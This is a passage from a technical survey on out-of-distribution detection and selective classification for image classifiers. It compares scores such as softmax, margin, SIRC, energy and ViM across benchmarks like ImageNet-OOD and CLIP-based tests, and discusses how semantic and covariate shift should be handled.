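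The theory has no separate category for the foggy zebra, because it recognises only two groups of inputs. The optimal rule rejects any input with p_in(x) = 0, so if p_in describes the training photographs and none of them shows fog, the foggy zebra looks like an input to reject. The rule tolerates changed appearance only if p_in includes the listed classes in all the conditions the system will meet. Full-spectrum tests define acceptable inputs this broadly, but a method that estimates p_in from clear photographs does not.

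### Estimating the density ratio

One minus a trained classifier's maximum softmax probability is a usable estimate of e(x). g(x) is harder to estimate because the training data contain no inputs from unlisted classes. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn a near-optimal selector from listed-class data alone for every possible distribution, unless it has only one selector to choose from. For example, two users with identical training data may later meet different unlisted classes. The algorithm gives both the same selector, although their best selectors differ. Every practical method therefore assumes something about the unlisted inputs or collects a sample of them.

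Xia and Bouganis assume that unlisted classes often produce unusual features. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), corrects the softmax probability s₁ with a second score s₂, which is low for unusual features:

SIRC = −(1 − s₁) × (1 + exp(−b × (s₂ − a)))

One choice for s₂ is the sum of the absolute feature values. Another is the negative of the residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary. The constant a is the average of s₂ on familiar data minus three standard deviations, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation. The second factor is 1.05 for an image with an average s₂, 2 for one that is three standard deviations below average, and 8.4 for one that is five below. An image with a softmax probability of 0.95 therefore has a doubt of about 0.05 if its s₂ is average, but 0.42 if its s₂ is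 five standard deviations below average.

The design responds to a weakness of OOD detectors. Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each score separates correct predictions from two other groups: wrong predictions on images of the listed classes, and images of unlisted classes. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random member of the other group. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The last column averages over nine collections of images.

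| Score | Right answers against in-list errors | Right answers against unlisted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| SIRC (softmax and residual) | at most 0.2 lower | 92.6 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| ViM (energy and residual) | 80.6 | 92.3 |

Energy and ViM gain about one point on unlisted classes and lose eight or more on in-list errors. On iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, energy separated right answers from unlisted classes no better than softmax (94.1 against 94.2), but it was the better OOD detector because it raised the scores of in-list errors. An OOD test counts that as success because those images belong to listed classes.

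SIRC also does little harm when its second score is useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone scored 38, worse than guessing, while SIRC scored 95.5 and softmax alone scored 95.8. But because SIRC multiplies where the optimal rule adds, it can't reject a confident answer just because the input's features are unusual. A softmax probability of 0.9999 leaves a doubt of 0.0001, and even multiplying that by 8.4 gives less than 0.001. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both conclude that SIRC is suboptimal in general.

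The plug-in estimators of Narasimhan and colleagues replace the two parts of the sum with estimates. The simpler version uses the maximum softmax probability and any existing OOD score. They prove that its loss exceeds that of the optimal rule by at most a constant times the errors in the two estimates. This bound is useful only if the OOD score behaves like a density ratio, which the common scores were not designed to do.

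Their ImageNet experiments support this. They measured the area under a curve of weighted errors against the fraction rejected, with errors on unlisted classes counting three times as much as errors on listed ones. The plug-in estimator with the residual had the lowest area on five of eight test sets. On photographs of faces it scored 0.145, against 0.178 for SIRC with the same residual and 0.241 for softmax. On ImageNet-O, a set chosen to fool a trained network, it scored 0.378, which was worse than softmax at 0.325. With the sum of absolute feature values as its OOD score, the plug-in estimator was worse than softmax on all eight sets, while SIRC with that score was either slightly better than softmax or at most 0.012 worse. Adding the two scores works well when the second one is good, but a user who can't check that score against unlisted classes may be safer with SIRC.

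The other version learns the ratio from a "wild" sample, a collection of unlabelled inputs recorded during use. It works in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled images as usual.
2. Train another output to distinguish the labelled images from the wild ones. This output gives an estimate of p_wild(x) / p_in(x).
3. If a fraction π of the wild sample belongs to listed classes, this ratio equals π + (1 − π) × g(x). For images that certainly belong to listed classes, g(x) is 0 and the ratio is just π, so averaging it over such images gives an estimate of π.
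4. Solve for g(x) and insert it into the optimal rule.

Franc and colleagues use a similar method, POSCOD, which estimates π while it learns to distinguish the two samples. They tested it with five sets of unlisted classes, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the area under the curve of their combined risk as a percentage, with α at 0.5; lower is better.

| Selector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
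|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC with the learned ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Sum of error chance and learned ratio | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The sum roughly halves the risk, which neither part does alone. Some of the sum's lead over SIRC comes from SIRC's default constants. When Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from a clean sample of unlisted classes and tuned both methods on the test data, SIRC scored 6.59 on SSB-hard and the sum scored 5.88, while SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO.

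In these experiments the wild sample contained images from the same collection as the later test, so it included the kind of unlisted class that the selector would have to reject. Narasimhan and colleagues also tried a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as the listed classes, general web photographs in the wild sample, and house numbers in the test. The estimator trained on the wild sample scored 0.315, barely better than softmax at 0.321, while a plug-in estimator that used no wild data reached 0.248. A wild sample therefore helps most when its unlisted classes resemble those that appear later.

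### Do detectors react to class or to appearance?

A detector that fits this view should rank a sketch of a listed class above a photograph of an unlisted one. Many older tests can't show whether it does, because their images of unlisted classes come from other sources and also differ from ImageNet in appearance. A detector may pass these tests by responding to the difference in photographic style.

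Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove this clue. They took images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 usual classes come, so both groups had gone through the same collection process. They removed classes that contain a listed class or are contained in one, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is listed. They also removed classes whose images could pass for a listed class. Nearly all the pictures in "aqualung", for example, show scuba divers, and "scuba diver" is a listed class. After about 26 hours of manual selection and checking, 31,807 images from 637 classes remained.

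They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for five of them. In every column the detector should give the listed classes the higher score.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
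| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, ViM beats softmax by 4.3 points. On ImageNet-OOD this lead disappears, and the best of the nine scores gains only 0.9. The last two columns are worse for this view, because all nine scores fall below 50 and so are more likely to reject a drawing of a listed class than a photograph of an unlisted one. Softmax, the oldest score, does this least often.

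Yang and colleagues showed the same sensitivity in a single image by zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich that the network had labelled correctly. The label stayed correct and the softmax probability fell only from about 100% to 98%, but ViM, which had ranked the original above 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, ranked the zoomed version above only 62%. Yang and colleagues also applied seven detectors to networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing that could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC should be near 50. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors still flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and rated noisy images as more familiar than clean ones. Part of their response therefore comes from the texture of an image rather than from anything the network has learned about classes.

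ImageNet-OOD is a limited test of this view. Yang and colleagues excluded everything under "organism" to avoid disputes over biological categories, so the dataset can't be used to test how detectors treat animals outside the label set. They also point out that the line between semantic and covariate shift depends on what a network has learned. A network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles. For that network, a cat may just be an unusual example of a known class, even though its label is new.

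### Detectors built on CLIP

The networks in that study had seen only ImageNet. Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP, with three new benchmarks.

ImageNet-X divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 listed and 500 unlisted ones and splits closely related classes between the halves. For instance, Dalmatians are listed but Great Pyrenees dogs are not. ImageNet-FS-X adds images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to both halves, so the change in appearance does little to distinguish listed from unlisted classes. Earlier full-spectrum tests changed the appearance of the listed classes only, so appearance still differed between the groups. The table shows the AUROC for four of the detectors. The first two columns use all 1,000 classes as the list and take unlisted classes from other datasets.

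| Detector | Distant unlisted classes | Similar unlisted classes | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (maximum softmax probability over the class names) | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| NegLabel (adds names of unrelated things) | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| CLIPN-A (uses prompts made for unlisted classes) | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| NegPrompt (learns such prompts from 16 images per class) | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 75.1 |

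Changed appearance lowered the nine detectors' scores by 3.7 to 7.3 points and barely changed their ranking. Scores fell by 12 to 23 points when the unlisted classes changed from distant ones to those in ImageNet-X. The comparison is rough because the length of the list and the source of the images also changed, but it suggests that similar unlisted classes hurt these detectors' performance more than changed appearance does.

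Wilds-FS-X uses pictures from real applications. Its wildlife part lists 91 animal classes. The unlisted group is 90 other animals and empty frames, and the covariate shift comes from new camera locations. MCM reached an AUROC of 76.4, but CLIP without extra training labelled only 8% of the listed animals correctly at familiar locations and 15% at new ones. A selector that accepted exactly the listed classes would therefore release mostly wrong labels. CoOp, which learns from a few examples per class, raised accuracy to about 41% but lowered the AUROC to 71.4. In the satellite part, the classes are types of building and land use, and the covariate shift comes from the year of the picture. No detector exceeded an AUROC of 56.5 there.

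ClusterMine, the method of Adaloglou and colleagues, doesn't need the user's list at all. It starts from about 79,000 nouns and adjectives and a set of unlabelled training images. CLIP's features sort the images into 4,000 clusters, each image votes for the word that CLIP finds closest, and the most frequent word in a cluster becomes its name. The words that name a cluster count as known and the rest as unknown. The score of a new image is

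sum of exp(similarity / τ) over the known words, divided by the same sum over all words

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the score favours the closest words. The unknown words matter here, because an image of an unlisted thing can match one of them and lose score. Adaloglou and colleagues tested the method with a large CLIP model on six sets of unlisted classes, including ImageNet-OOD. They left those images alone and changed only the appearance of the listed classes. The table gives the average AUROC.

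| Images of listed classes | ClusterMine | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 86.8 | 84.4 |

Adaloglou and colleagues describe ClusterMine as robust to covariate shift, but its advantage over NegLabel is about as large on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A as on the original images. NegLabel does better on drawings and other renditions. Both methods' performance drops most on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that another network misclassified.

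The convolutional networks tended to give higher scores to photographs of unlisted classes than to sketches of listed ones, whereas both CLIP-based methods rank the sketches higher more than 92% of the time. The two studies use different unlisted images, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap, since ClusterMine also reaches 91.5 on ImageNet-OOD when the listed images are unaltered. With a large CLIP model, a detector can therefore come fairly close to rejecting unlisted classes while tolerating changed appearance, at least when the unlisted classes aren't closely related to the listed ones.

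### Flagging both shifts in driving

Some engineers deliberately depart from this view. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) want a monitor to raise an alarm at both unknown objects on the road and fog. Their monitor passes the training scenes through a large pretrained image network, fits a probability density to the resulting features, and flags any new scene whose features have a low density. It uses no label list, so it cannot distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift.

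The best monitor combined the image encoder of Grounding DINO, an object-detection model, with a normalizing flow, a network that learns a density by transforming the data into a standard bell curve. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, it missed 16% of scenes with real obstacles on the road and 2% of those with artificially inserted objects. Among scenes with changed appearance, it missed none of those with dense artificial fog, 2% of those at night, 36% of those with light fog and 35% of those in real rain.

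To find out whether the alarms point to errors, Keser and colleagues took networks trained on Cityscapes street scenes and had them divide Indian street scenes into regions such as road, car and pedestrian. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, the overlap was 43.6% on all the Indian images, 44.7% on the most familiar-looking three quarters and 49.4% on the most familiar-looking quarter. Density carries some information about errors, but a gain of about six percentage points is too small to justify rejecting three quarters of the images.

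In a longer preprint by Keser and colleagues, the same monitor accepted almost none of the Indian scenes at the threshold that accepts 95% of the Cityscapes scenes. A car with this monitor would abstain almost everywhere in India, even where its network works. The filtering experiment avoided this only because it ranked the Indian images against one another.

Flagging both shifts is reasonable when nobody knows yet how well the perception network performs in the new conditions, a mistake could injure someone, and there is a fallback, such as handing control to the driver. It also suits a manufacturer that must guard a network whose internals it cannot access. There is less reason to flag fog once tests show that the network handles it adequately. The operator can then add foggy scenes to the data that define what is familiar, and the monitor should flag fog less often.

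## The view that a classifier should reject whatever it would get wrong

One classifier may recognise a zebra in fog while another calls it a horse. Some researchers conclude that a selector should accept the first answer and reject the second, so that what it rejects depends on the classifier's own mistakes and not on the kind of shift. Inputs from unlisted classes still call for abstention. Heng and Soh, who derive confidence scores from likelihood ratios, share this aim, but Liang and colleagues worked it out for both shifts together. They distinguish three types of error by the input that causes them:

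| Type | Input | How often the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | sometimes |
| B | from an unlisted class | always |
| C | from a listed class, with changed appearance | sometimes |

Most earlier research dealt with one type at a time, with selective classification covering Type A and OOD detection covering Type B. Research on Type C mainly tried to make classifiers more robust rather than have them abstain. Liang and colleagues want one selector for all three types and call this task generalised selective classification. They compute coverage and selective risk over the whole mixture of inputs and count every accepted error equally, whatever its type. Because users in fields such as medicine may prefer low risk to high coverage, they report the average selective risk over the lowest coverages (for example, from 0 to 10%) as well as the full AURC.

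They regard OOD detection as a weaker goal because it leaves errors on listed classes in place and, in practice, also rejects many familiar inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. To show this, they tested EVA, an accurate ImageNet classifier, on the ImageNet validation images mixed with ImageNet-O, a set of images from unlisted classes. ViM separated the two groups with an AUROC of 94.4, against 76.5 for the margin. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ImageNet images, ViM also accepted 28% of the unlisted ones and the margin accepted 82%. The margin was still the better selector. Its selective risk fell as it rejected more images, while ViM's rose because ViM barely distinguished EVA's right answers on ImageNet from its wrong ones.

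### Two earlier studies

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues had already compared scores across several shifts with a new benchmark, FD-Shifts. They objected to testing detectors on whether an image is an "outlier" because, under covariate shift, people can disagree about how much blur makes an image an outlier, but whether the classifier mislabelled it is a matter of fact. They also added sub-class shift, in which a classifier trained to recognise apes is tested on a species of ape that was missing from its training data. This counts as covariate shift here because the correct label, "ape", is in the label set.

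The table gives some of Jaeger and colleagues' results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, as AURC times 100. For the second column, they trained the network on broader classes and held back one member of each. In the last two columns, they left out errors on listed classes, so these columns show only how well a score separates right answers from inputs that belong to unlisted classes.

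| Score | Familiar images | New sub-classes | Corruptions | Unlisted: CIFAR-10 | Unlisted: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.42 | 7.00 | 6.90 | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Maximum logit | 2.35 | 8.61 | 7.90 | 22.6 | 45.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.14 | 15.8 | 8.34 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Softmax did best wherever the true class was on the list. The other two scores led slightly on CIFAR-10, and only the maximum logit led on house numbers. On wildlife photographs with unlisted animals, the Mahalanobis distance did much worse than softmax (36.0 against 26.7). Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Traub and colleagues repeated the benchmark with their own measure, which puts less weight on high-confidence errors, and again found no score that consistently beat softmax. Averaging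 the softmax output over repeated runs, with random parts of the network switched off, improved on plain softmax in most settings.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, made the dependence on the classifier explicit. They observed that rejecting all changed-looking images would be right only if the classifier got every one of them wrong, and accepting them all would be right only if it made no mistakes. The accuracies they measured, in per cent, lie mostly between these extremes:

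| Classifier | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 35.5 | 60.6 | 22.8 |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer (ViT-L/14) | 59.6 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

A user who accepts ResNet-50's answer for every sketch gets wrong answers 76% of the time. With the largest CLIP model, 88% of the answers lost by rejecting every image in ImageNet-R would have been right. ResNet-50 scores zero on ImageNet-A because the dataset contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

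Averly and Chao then tested five scores on ImageNet classifiers of several designs. Softmax was best at finding errors on familiar images and generally on images whose appearance had changed, but no single score was best at finding images from unlisted classes. More accurate classifiers usually made all three kinds of error easier to find. However, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than the standard version but worse at flagging its own errors and images from unlisted classes.

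Their definition also changes how a user should set the threshold. In OOD detection, the usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the familiar images the classifier gets right instead. Since wrong answers tend to have lower scores, this threshold is higher and accepts fewer images from unlisted classes with all five scores.

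### Softmax scores and the scale of the logits

Both studies favoured softmax, but neither included the margin. Liang and colleagues prefer the margin because rescaling the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change the softmax ranking but not the margin ranking. Let z₁ be the largest logit, z₂ the second largest and so on, and multiply them all by a positive constant λ. The maximum softmax probability is then

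1 / (1 + exp(−λ(z₁ − z₂)) + exp(−λ(z₁ − z₃)) + …)

The sum has one term for the gap between the top logit and each of the others. With a small λ, all the gaps contribute. As λ grows, the terms for the larger gaps shrink fastest, until only the smallest gap matters, which is the margin. For large λ the probability is approximately

exp(−exp(−λ(z₁ − z₂)))

This rises with the margin, so the softmax ranking approaches the margin ranking. Liang and colleagues prove the same limit for entropy. A researcher can therefore change the AURC of softmax by changing λ, without changing any of the predicted labels.

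Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a plane. Four classes form round clouds with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, centred at (0.71, 0.71) and its mirror images in the other three quadrants. The best classifier assigns each point to the class of its quadrant, so the two axes are the decision boundaries. Its logit for a class is the dot product of the point with that class's centre, so the margin is √2 times the point's distance to the nearest axis.

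Two invented points show how the scores differ:

| Point | True chance that the label is right | Softmax with λ = 1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1.2) | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The first point lies almost on a boundary but far from the origin, and softmax gives it higher confidence although its label is less likely to be right. Liang and colleagues found this pattern across the whole plane. When 20% of the points had to be rejected, softmax mainly rejected those near the origin, while the margin rejected those near a boundary. The error comes from the scale, not the softmax function itself. With λ at 1/0.15, or about 6.7, softmax equals the true probability in this example and ranks the two points correctly. But for a real network, nobody knows the right λ in advance.

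Rejecting points near a boundary also helps under moderate covariate shift. When Liang and colleagues moved every point by a random amount of up to 0.5 in each direction, most points that crossed into the wrong quadrant stayed close to the boundary, and the margin still gave the best risk-coverage curve. With shifts of up to 2, many wrong points lay deep inside other quadrants, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. Liang and colleagues argue that nobody would deploy a classifier that performs so badly before abstaining.

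For unlisted classes, they offer only an intuition. If an input belongs to none of the listed classes, no logit should be much larger than the others, so the margin should be small. In the plane, this holds for a fifth class centred on the origin, where the margin is 0. But a fifth class centred on (2, 2) would have a typical margin of 2.8, well above the margin of 1 at the centre of a listed class. Experiments are needed to show which case a real unlisted class resembles.

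### Results with EVA

Liang and colleagues tested EVA, which labels 88.8% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, on four test sets. One was the validation images alone, and the others added 19 kinds of corruption at medium strength, the unlisted classes of OpenImage-O, or both. The first number in each cell is the AURC times 100, and the second is the average risk over the first 10% of coverage, also times 100.

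| Score | ImageNet | With corruptions | With unlisted classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.39 / 0.16 | 4.77 / 0.24 | 11.7 / 1.04 | 5.43 / 0.34 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.38 / 3.20 | 5.93 / 4.52 | 12.6 / 13.1 | 6.56 / 5.21 |
| SIRC | 3.36 / 2.23 | 5.83 / 3.71 | 13.7 / 15.8 | 6.52 / 4.61 |
| Energy | 6.90 / 8.13 | 11.1 / 12.8 | 18.1 / 27.3 | 11.8 / 14.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.58 / 0.99 | 6.78 / 1.22 | 10.8 / 1.18 | 7.16 / 1.24 |

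The largest differences are among the most confident answers. With unlisted classes in the mixture, about 13% of the answers with the highest softmax scores are wrong, against 1% for the margin. Softmax, SIRC and energy all have a higher risk in the first 10% of coverage than on average, so a cautious user who raises the threshold far enough gets worse answers. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this problem and has the lowest AURC with unlisted classes. However, its performance depends on the number of neighbours, and Liang and colleagues used the number that worked best in their tests.

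Rounding error may explain part of the poor result for softmax. Jaeger and colleagues found that very high softmax probabilities often round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, which erases the order among the most confident answers. The effect is largest in vision transformers such as EVA. Switching to 64 bits reduced the AURC times 100 from 0.46 to 0.19 for one such network on ImageNet images grouped into broad classes. But rounding can't explain the results for energy, which doesn't use the softmax and still did worse.

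The margin's AURC is almost five times as high with unlisted classes as without them, but most of this rise doesn't come from a worse ranking. EVA's error rate at full coverage goes from 11% to 34%, so even a perfect selector would see its AURC times 100 rise from 0.7 to 6.6. Correcting for this with the formula for NAURC gives:

| Score | NAURC on ImageNet | NAURC with unlisted classes |
|---|---|---|
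| Margin | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| SIRC | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Energy | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The margin is the only score here whose ranking gets clearly worse when unlisted classes are added to the mixture. It is still better than softmax, but it works best for finding errors on inputs from listed classes.

Its lead is smaller with other ImageNet classifiers. The next table gives the results for the mixture of ImageNet and unlisted classes, again multiplied by 100.

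| Classifier | Margin, first 10% | Softmax, first 10% | Margin, AURC | Softmax, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 1.04 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| ConvNext | 0.58 | 5.86 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNext | 0.59 | 7.44 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| VOLO | 1.30 | 2.54 | 13.3 | 12.7 |

At low coverage the margin is better for all four classifiers, but over all coverages softmax is slightly better for two of them. The two scores were about equal on wildlife photographs from new camera locations (10.0 for the margin and 10.1 for softmax) and on product reviews by new users (14.2 and 14.0). In the first 10% of coverage on the wildlife photographs, softmax was better, at 1.38 against 1.84. The margin is therefore a good choice for someone who needs a few very reliable answers from an ImageNet classifier, but it isn't better on every dataset.

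*TrustLoRA* (2025), a method for adapting classifiers, defines failure detection as accepting only correct answers on known classes, which is also the target of generalised selective classification. The approach has also spread to medical images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the margin as a baseline for finding a classifier's wrong decisions and judges each score by its AURC.

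### How the mixture decides the result

Adding the same unlisted images raises the margin's AURC (×100) from 2.39 to 11.7 in one case and from 4.77 to 5.43 in the other. The increases differ because the other groups differ in size.

| Mixture | Original images | Corrupted images | Unlisted images | Share unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with unlisted classes | 50,000 | 0 | 17,256 | 26% |
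| ImageNet with both | 50,000 | 950,000 | 17,256 | 1.7% |

Each validation photograph appears once in its original form and 19 times with corruptions, while each image from an unlisted class appears once. Corrupted images therefore make up 93% of the largest mixture, so results on it mostly measure performance under covariate shift. These shares follow from the sizes of the datasets and don't estimate how often unlisted classes occur in real use.

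The share of unlisted images also determines which score does better over all coverages. The nearest-neighbour distance beats the margin when 26% of the images are unlisted (10.8 against 11.7, where lower is better) and loses when 1.7% are (7.16 against 5.43). A user who wants the classifier to answer most inputs would therefore need to know roughly how common unlisted classes are before choosing a score. A user who wants answers only for the most confident tenth of inputs could use the margin in both cases.

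Even without unlisted classes, the better score can depend on the mixture. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, explain why with a simple construction. Suppose there are K groups of images. Within each group, a score separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but it also places every image of one group above every image of the next. The AUROC is then 1 in each group. In an equal mixture of groups with the same error rate of one half, it is only

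1/2 + 1/(2K)

or 0.625 for four groups, because comparisons between images from different groups come out right only half the time.

Movahhedrad and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths, and found that changing the mix of corruptions rarely changed which score won. They compared four scores in pairs at each strength, which gave 18 comparisons. In 14 of these, one score won on every kind of corruption in a first set of photographs. In a second set, ten of the 14 winners stayed ahead under every possible mixture of corruptions, three were undecided, and one was reversed. The reversal was between the margin and energy scores at the strongest corruption, where the earlier winner lost by at least 0.05 under one mixture. When the researchers grouped the corruptions into four families, 15 comparisons had a consistent winner, and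 all 15 winners held up.

### Errors that nobody could tune for

Supporters of separate OOD detection can accept the goal of rejecting every error and still doubt that one score will achieve it. Users can tune a score only on errors they have labelled examples of, and most of these involve inputs from the listed classes. A score that catches these errors may not catch inputs from unlisted classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and argues that the features and logits of a classifier trained only on the listed classes are often unsuited to detecting inputs from other classes.

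Results under both shifts at once give this doubt some support. In the tests with corrupted images in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), softmax separated listed from unlisted classes with an average AUROC of only 61.7, and energy with 60.8. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input, reached 86.5, while ViM fell to 21.0, far below chance. But giving a low score to a corrupted image from a listed class lowers AUROC even when the classifier mislabels the image and a selector should reject it. Softmax may therefore be a better selector than its AUROC suggests.

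Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose accepting an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score are each above their own threshold. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier, with softmax as the confidence score. The table gives their AURC times 100. They count coverage over the listed classes only, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for EVA.

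| Selector | Similar unlisted classes | Distant unlisted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis distance | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| Softmax and energy | 24.1 | 9.8 |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance lowers the AURC by 21% for distant classes but by only 6% for similar ones, and adding energy barely lowers it. Even these gains are optimistic because, at each coverage, the measure uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test images, so a second score can never make the result worse.

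Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unlisted classes, then applied them to CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits as the unlisted classes. They measured the F1 score, which is high when most accepted answers are right and the selector keeps most of the inputs it should. Softmax alone reached 24.4, an OOD score called ReAct reached 24.9, and the two together reached 26.0. With the best thresholds for the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9. Setting the thresholds on different unlisted classes lowered the pair's score by about six points, several times the gain from adding the second score.

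The optimal SCOD rule accounts for both kinds of error with a single threshold, and it can reject images that would narrowly pass a separate test for each.

### Right answers by luck and errors of unequal cost

A classifier can also be right by chance on an image that is too damaged to support a reliable answer. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and holds that a detector should discard predictions at the impossible end. A rule that rejects only errors would keep the predictions there that happen to be correct. The two positions differ less in practice, because a selector can only estimate the chance that an answer is wrong. If most answers to such images are wrong, a good estimate leads it to reject the correct ones too.

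Costs raise a more serious difficulty. Generalised selective classification counts all accepted errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. For example, a system that sorts skin diseases might confuse two listed conditions that have the same treatment, or give a harmless label to a dangerous condition that isn't on its list. Suppose two selectors each accept 800 answers:

| Selector | In-list errors | Errors on unlisted classes | Total | Total if unlisted errors count three times |
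|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Second | 15 | 30 | 45 | 105 |

The second selector has the lower selective risk, but the first is better if an error on an unlisted class does three times as much harm as one on a listed class. AURC would not show this difference. Liang and colleagues leave unequal penalties for different classes to future work. The SCOD rule already includes a penalty for accepting an input from an unlisted class, but using it requires separate estimates for the two kinds of error, and the margin gives only one number for both.

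## The view that covariate shift matters most when the label list is large and adjustable

The mixtures that Liang and colleagues tested don't show how common unlisted classes are in real use. In *Know When to Abstain*, which was posted in May 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Heng and Soh concentrate on covariate shift, partly because researchers have studied it less than semantic shift. They also argue that it is becoming more important because vision-language models have large label lists that users can fit to the task, which makes "most practical shifts in deployment covariate in nature".

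The claim takes up a few sentences of the paper. Most of the rest develops new confidence scores, which could work well even if the claim were wrong.

### From an editable list to changed appearance

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If a class is missing from the list, the user can add its name without collecting images or retraining the model.
2. Once the name is on the list, inputs from that class are no longer semantic shift.
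3. The remaining differences between the training data and later inputs are therefore differences in appearance.

The first step describes how CLIP works, and the second follows from the definition of semantic shift. The third is true only of classes that someone has actually added to the label list.

Fitting a label list to a task often means shortening it, as Heng and Soh did for three of their test sets. A shorter list gives the model fewer labels to confuse, but it is also more likely to omit a class that appears in the images.

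The argument depends on three premises that the paper doesn't state. One is that somebody knows which classes to add to the label list. That is plausible for a shop sorting pictures of its own products, but much less plausible for a camera in a public place. A user could discover missing classes by looking through the rejected inputs, but only if the selector rejects inputs from those classes. Keeping the list up to date this way therefore requires a selector that already handles semantic shift.

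*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) assumes the opposite, that the vocabulary used to adapt a model omits some of the classes in the data. Its method reconstructs the missing part of the label space from unlabelled images. The experiments leave out different fractions of the class names on eight benchmarks. Because the researchers chose those fractions, the results don't show how often real lists are incomplete. Miller and co-authors object more generally that any finite list leaves something out.

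The argument also depends on the model being able to recognise the added concept. Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, describe the performance of vision-language models in new, specialised or underrepresented fields as inconsistent, and add that users in these fields often have no labelled images to test it on. In the wildlife test by Noda and colleagues, for example, CLIP without extra training mislabelled most of the animals on its list. If the name of a missing species is added to the list, a model like that will probably still mislabel the species, though the error is no longer certain.

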